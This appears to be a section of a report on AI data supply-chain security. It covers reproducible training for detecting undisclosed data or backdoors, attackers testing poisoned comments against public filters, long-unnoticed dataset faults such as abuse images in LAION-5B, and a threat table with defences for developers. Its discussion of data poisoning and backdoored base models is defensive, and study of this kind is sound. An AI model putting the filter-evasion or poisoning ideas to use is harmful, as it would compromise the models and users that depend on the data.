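Training a model again on the same data, or compressing the same model again, may not give exactly the same weights, because rounding depends on the order of calculations. *OPEN-1B* (2026) points out that a publisher could therefore add undisclosed data or a backdoor, and users couldn't prove that the model differed from its description. Its developers fixed the order of every calculation, so anyone can rerun a single training step on one ordinary machine and compare the result exactly. This would reveal undisclosed additions, but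 not poison in the data that the publisher declares.

For small developers, open weights matter more than open data. A company that makes software for landlords can build on Alibaba's Qwen for free, even though Alibaba keeps the training data secret. Open data matters to a small firm mainly if it wants to train a model from scratch or worries about lawsuits, because the firm can then check what the data contains and where it came from.

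Openness also helps attackers. Graf and colleagues could test their planted comments against Ai2's filters because the filters were public, and an attacker could do the same. Berghoff and colleagues would answer that a defence shouldn't depend on secrecy, because an attacker may learn how it works anyway. Still, a secret filter is harder to evade for an attacker without inside access, so publishing it weakens security somewhat.

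Baack and colleagues acknowledge another conflict. When maintainers honour requests to delete data, the dataset keeps changing, so later researchers can't work with exactly the same version.

### How long did public faults go unnoticed?

If many people check open data, they should find serious faults quickly. They often haven't.

LAION-5B was public for more than a year before the Stanford researcher reported that it contained links to child abuse images. LAION then checked the dataset against lists from outside organisations and, according to The Decoder, removed 2,236 links, more than twice as many as the Stanford investigation had confirmed.

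In 2025 the Canadian Centre for Child Protection examined NudeNet, a dataset of more than 700,000 images that researchers use to build nudity detectors. 404 Media's *AI Dataset for Detecting Nudity Contained Child Sexual Abuse Images* reports that the charity found more than 120 images of identified or known victims. By then, more than 250 academic works had cited or used the dataset, apparently without any of the researchers raising the alarm.

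Microsoft's open link and the faulty checks in SWE-bench Verified were also public for well over a year before Wiz and OpenAI reported them. Baack and colleagues say that many people misunderstand even the licensing of Ai2's Dolma dataset. They believe it is openly licensed because the collection carries an open licence, but the texts inside it do not.

Most people download a dataset to train a model, so a dataset can have many users without many people checking it. Specialists found the faults by looking for them, sometimes with tools that ordinary users don't have, such as lists of known abuse images.

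Private data may be no safer than public data. No outsider could have found the abuse images in Amazon's training data before Amazon did, and the public learned the details of Anthropic's pirated books through a lawsuit. Nobody can say how long faults usually last in private datasets, because only their owners can inspect them. Publishing a dataset lets outsiders check it but doesn't guarantee that they will.

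### Four arrangements compared

The table compares four ways of getting data or a model. A "verified copy" is one the developer has downloaded once, checked against a signature or hash where one exists, converted to a safe format and stored.

| Threat | Fetch it from outside each time | Keep a verified copy | Buy it from a supplier | Make it in-house |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone changes the file later | Exposed | Protected, except from own staff and intruders | Same, after delivery | Same |
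| The file runs malicious code | Exposed at every download | Exposed only at the first opening | Exposed only at the first opening | Protected |
| The source disappears | Exposed | Protected | Protected after delivery | Protected |
| The data was harmful from the start | Exposed | Exposed | Strangers have less access, but contractors can do harm | Exposed if the text comes from the web or from users |
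| The base model has a backdoor | Exposed | Exposed | Exposed | Strangers can't plant one directly, but poisoned web text might |
| A break-in reveals private data or plans | Little to steal | Little to steal | Exposed at the supplier and at home | Exposed at home |
| An insider tampers | The publisher's staff, at any time | The publisher's staff before the download, own staff afterwards | The supplier's staff, then own staff | Own staff, at every stage |
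| Outsiders can't check the data | Depends on the publisher | Depends on the publisher | Usually true | True unless the developer publishes it |

Fetching files from outside each time has almost no security advantage over keeping a verified copy, except that fixes arrive automatically. Making the data in-house offers the most protection when the developer can do it without the web, but it also makes the developer most dependent on its own staff and security.

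### What should each kind of developer choose?

The landlords' software company should keep a verified copy of its base model and of the public dataset. It can't afford to replace the model, and with ten people it probably wouldn't vet staff or guard servers better than a large model developer does. It should make its own private test and could also write some of its own training examples, starting with urgent cases where a wrong answer could hurt someone.

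The firm needs to protect the little private data it has. Only two or three people need permission to change the training files. When it shares a file, it can follow Microsoft's advice to use a read-only link that opens only that file and expires within an hour.

A hospital can sometimes follow the German advice almost completely. Suppose it wants to predict which patients will need to return within a month, using their ages, diagnoses and test results. Berghoff and colleagues report that for data in tables, including health data, decision trees and lists of rules do better than neural networks in most cases. A decision tree is a series of simple questions, such as whether the patient is over 70. The comparison dates from 2020, but the hospital can easily repeat it on its own records.

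A small decision tree trained on in-house medical records needs no base model and no text from the web. Staff can also read its rules, so they could notice one that made no medical sense. The remaining dangers are wrong entries in the records, dishonest staff and theft. Theft would be especially serious because the records are so private.

Reading X-rays is different, because simple models can't compete with neural networks on images. Few hospitals have enough images to train a good network from scratch, so most would keep a verified copy of a pretrained model and fine-tune it on their own scans, on isolated machines. The base model might still have a backdoor. Berghoff and colleagues suggest running several models that learned from different data and comparing their answers. The hospital could use models from two developers and send every disagreement to a doctor. This would fail if both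 developers had trained on the same poisoned images.

A leading laboratory already trains its own base models, but it can't avoid strangers' text in pretraining. It has more control over post-training data, which is small enough for the laboratory to know who wrote each example. Producing more of this data in-house would protect the laboratory from breaches and careless contractors at its suppliers. It would also give the laboratory's own employees more opportunity to plant malicious data, so the laboratory should first restrict who can change the data and log every change.

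A laboratory that keeps its data private could still let a few outsiders inspect it. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* proposes that developers describe their defences against insiders confidentially to regulators, because a public description could help a malicious employee. Under similar terms, regulators or independent auditors could search training data for abuse images, test questions and known propaganda without giving competitors or attackers a copy. This would provide some of the scrutiny that open datasets allow, though from far fewer people.
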